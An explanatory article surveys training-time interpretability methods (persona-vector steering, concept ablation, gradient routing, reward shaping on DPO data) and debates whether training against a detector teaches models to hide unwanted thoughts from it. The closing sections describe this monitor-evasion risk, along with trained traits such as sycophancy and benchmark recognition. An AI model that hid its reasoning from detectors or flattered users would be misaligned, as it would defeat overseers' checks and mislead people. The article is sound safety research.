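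The measurement did correctly predict one asymmetry before training began. The "evil" vector turned the gradient against both evil and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user), while the sycophancy vector turned it against sycophancy only. After fine-tuning, the evil vector had lowered sycophancy from 94.1 to 59.2, but the sycophancy vector had lowered evil only from 91.7 to 81.4. Measuring a component of the gradient can therefore help researchers choose an intervention, though it can't guarantee the result.

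### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt et al., 2025) deletes a concept's direction from the activations, but only during training. Later layers then can't use that direction to lower the loss, and no gradient passes back along it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) contrasts this with steering, which changes how much of the learning signal the concept accounts for.

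Ablation can influence which of several solutions a model finds, but it should have trouble when every solution needs the concept being removed. Deleting the sky signal during training forces the small plane network to learn a better rule based on engines, while deleting h₁ in the small pirate network just makes h₂ learn pirate speech.

According to Bhalla and colleagues, earlier tests of ablation and related methods mostly used small, artificial datasets with misleading correlations added on purpose. A model can usually fit such a dataset without using the misleading cue. Success on these tests is good evidence that researchers can steer a model away from an unnecessary cue, but weaker evidence that they could keep a model from learning pirate speech while it learns maths from answers written in pirate speech.

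### Gradient routing

Gradient routing lets the model learn unwanted material but controls which part of the network learns it, so that researchers can later delete that part. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiplied gradients by masks that depend on the training example. A mask of 1 lets the gradient through to part of the network, and a mask of 0 blocks it. The masks affect which weights learn from each example, but not the network's predictions during training.

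In the pirate network, this means blocking h₂'s share of each update instead of h₁'s. All the pirate speech then accumulates in h₁, and deleting h₁ after training returns the output to 0. Because h₁ learns the unwanted behaviour, the error falls and nothing keeps pushing h₂ to learn it.

Routing can also help when researchers have labelled only some of the unwanted examples. Suppose training alternates between a labelled pirate text, which updates only h₁, and an unlabelled one, which updates both h₁ and h₂. After training, h₁ is about 0.68 and h₂ about 0.32, so deleting h₁ removes about two thirds of the pirate speech. Filtering the labelled texts out of the training data would remove none of it, because the unlabelled ones would still bring the output to 1. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. The chosen region already makes useful predictions on unlabelled examples, which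 leaves less for the rest of the network to learn.

They found evidence of absorption in a language model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. They tried to remove the model's ability to predict stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, which made up a fifth of the training data. When they labelled only some of these stories, routing followed by deletion removed more of the ability than filtering did. When they labelled all of them, filtering suppressed the ability better after the model trained again on 64 of these stories. Routing also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, especially when they routed more data.

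The drawback is clearer in a test on a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters. Cloud and colleagues chose 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and routed their gradients to 80 MLP dimensions in each of the first eight layers. After deleting those dimensions, they fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on ordinary web text to repair it. They then retrained it for 20 steps on two biology documents to see how easily it regained its ability in virology.

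| Test text | Rise in loss after deletion (nats) | Rise after repair and retraining (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Biology, without the 20 tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

The deletion at first damaged the model's predictions of ordinary text more than its predictions of biology text. After repair and retraining, the remaining increase in loss was equivalent to lowering each token's probability by about 17% on average for biology text, compared with 3% for ordinary text. This effect is selective and extends beyond the 20 tokens, but the model had recovered most of its ability to predict biology text. The results also depend heavily on which data, regions and mask values the researchers choose.

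Gradient routing sets the meaning of part of an update in advance by controlling which examples can change which weights. This is closer to Stein and Raidl's suggestion of building interpretable algorithms from the start than to interpreting the gradients of an ordinary training run.

### Changing what preference data teach

Bhalla and colleagues, also from Goodfire, tried several interventions in a more realistic setting. They trained models with DPO on Dolci, an open dataset of preferred and rejected responses. Before training, they looked for groups of sparse autoencoder features that were more active in the preferred responses than the rejected ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, these differences explained about 90% of the variation in how much each group of features changed over training. Features can therefore indicate well what a whole dataset teaches, though this result doesn't test the labels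 on any single update.

Reward shaping subtracts a multiple of a concept's score from the reward for each response. Suppose the preferred response has a reward of 2, the rejected one has a reward of 1, and the preferred response scores 0.8 higher for emojis. Subtracting the full emoji score reduces the reward gap from 1 to 0.2, which weakens the training signal for using emojis without editing the gradient directly.

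The researchers tried to block one formatting habit at a time: bold text, long dashes, emojis, horizontal lines or tables. Reward shaping and filtering out individual tokens worked best overall, generally with little loss of accuracy on standard tests. But blocking one habit usually reduced the others too. Using sparse autoencoder features made the interventions more precise but weaker, perhaps because the autoencoder had split each habit among several features.

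Narrower behaviours were harder to block. The researchers targeted flattery in answers about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognizing which benchmark a question came from, and inventing links to resources on sensitive topics. Even with the best intervention for each behaviour, only the invented links showed a statistically reliable reduction. DPO still strengthened the fan fiction behaviour somewhat after the researchers deleted matching examples from the preference data. They suggest that the model learned it from other, related examples.

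### Does training with a tool weaken the tool?

Critics worry that using interpretability during training will make models harder to interpret. The opening post of *Goodfire and training on interpretability*, a LessWrong discussion, links the proposal to "the Most Forbidden Technique", which means penalizing a model when a detector finds bad thoughts. The penalty can teach the model to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses. One commenter suggested that choosing among components of the gradient might be different. Another replied that it would be different only if researchers could identify and correctly interpret every component, because otherwise the pressure would move into the components that nobody has labelled or fully understood.

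Goodfire accepts that simple versions of its approach have this problem. Its main reply is that an intervention should not "fight" backpropagation, and that some modified methods have kept working through a lot of training. In one example, published later in February 2026 as *Features as Rewards*, a probe (a small classifier that reads activations) rewards a model for avoiding hallucinations. The probe reads a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can change its reward only by writing different text, not by changing its own activations. Goodfire says that this worked over billions of tokens and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. The result is relevant to whether a tool keeps working through training, but the method rewards whole responses and doesn't select components of a gradient.

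The experiments support the objection when fitting the data requires the behaviour and the intervention removes only one way of producing it. Grant and colleagues found that removing the "evil" component left the trait almost unchanged. Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals of harmful requests by steering the model on preferred responses, some of which complied with such requests. Afterwards, the steering vector had less effect on refusals, and a vector recalculated from the trained model was weaker too. Steering on the rejected responses instead, to account for the refusals among them, worked better and kept the vector more usable.

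The objection is weaker against methods that leave no error for the unlabelled parts to correct. Preventative steering supplies the trait, and gradient routing gives it a separate place to develop. In the available results, these methods reduce the targeted behaviour, but with substantial leakage and harm to other learning. Researchers also chose the traits or data in advance. In Goodfire's larger proposal, a language model would read the components of each example's gradient and decide which to keep. This would need reliable labels for far more of the gradient.

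Researchers also hope to use interpretability to check finished models, and a tool used in training may no longer provide an independent check. Goodfire suggests training with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and testing with slower ones that work differently. It calls this hypothetical and acknowledges that today's most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so one change in the representation could make several of them fail. A stronger test of any intervention would therefore be to search for the blocked concept with a tool that wasn't used in training and doesn't share those assumptions.
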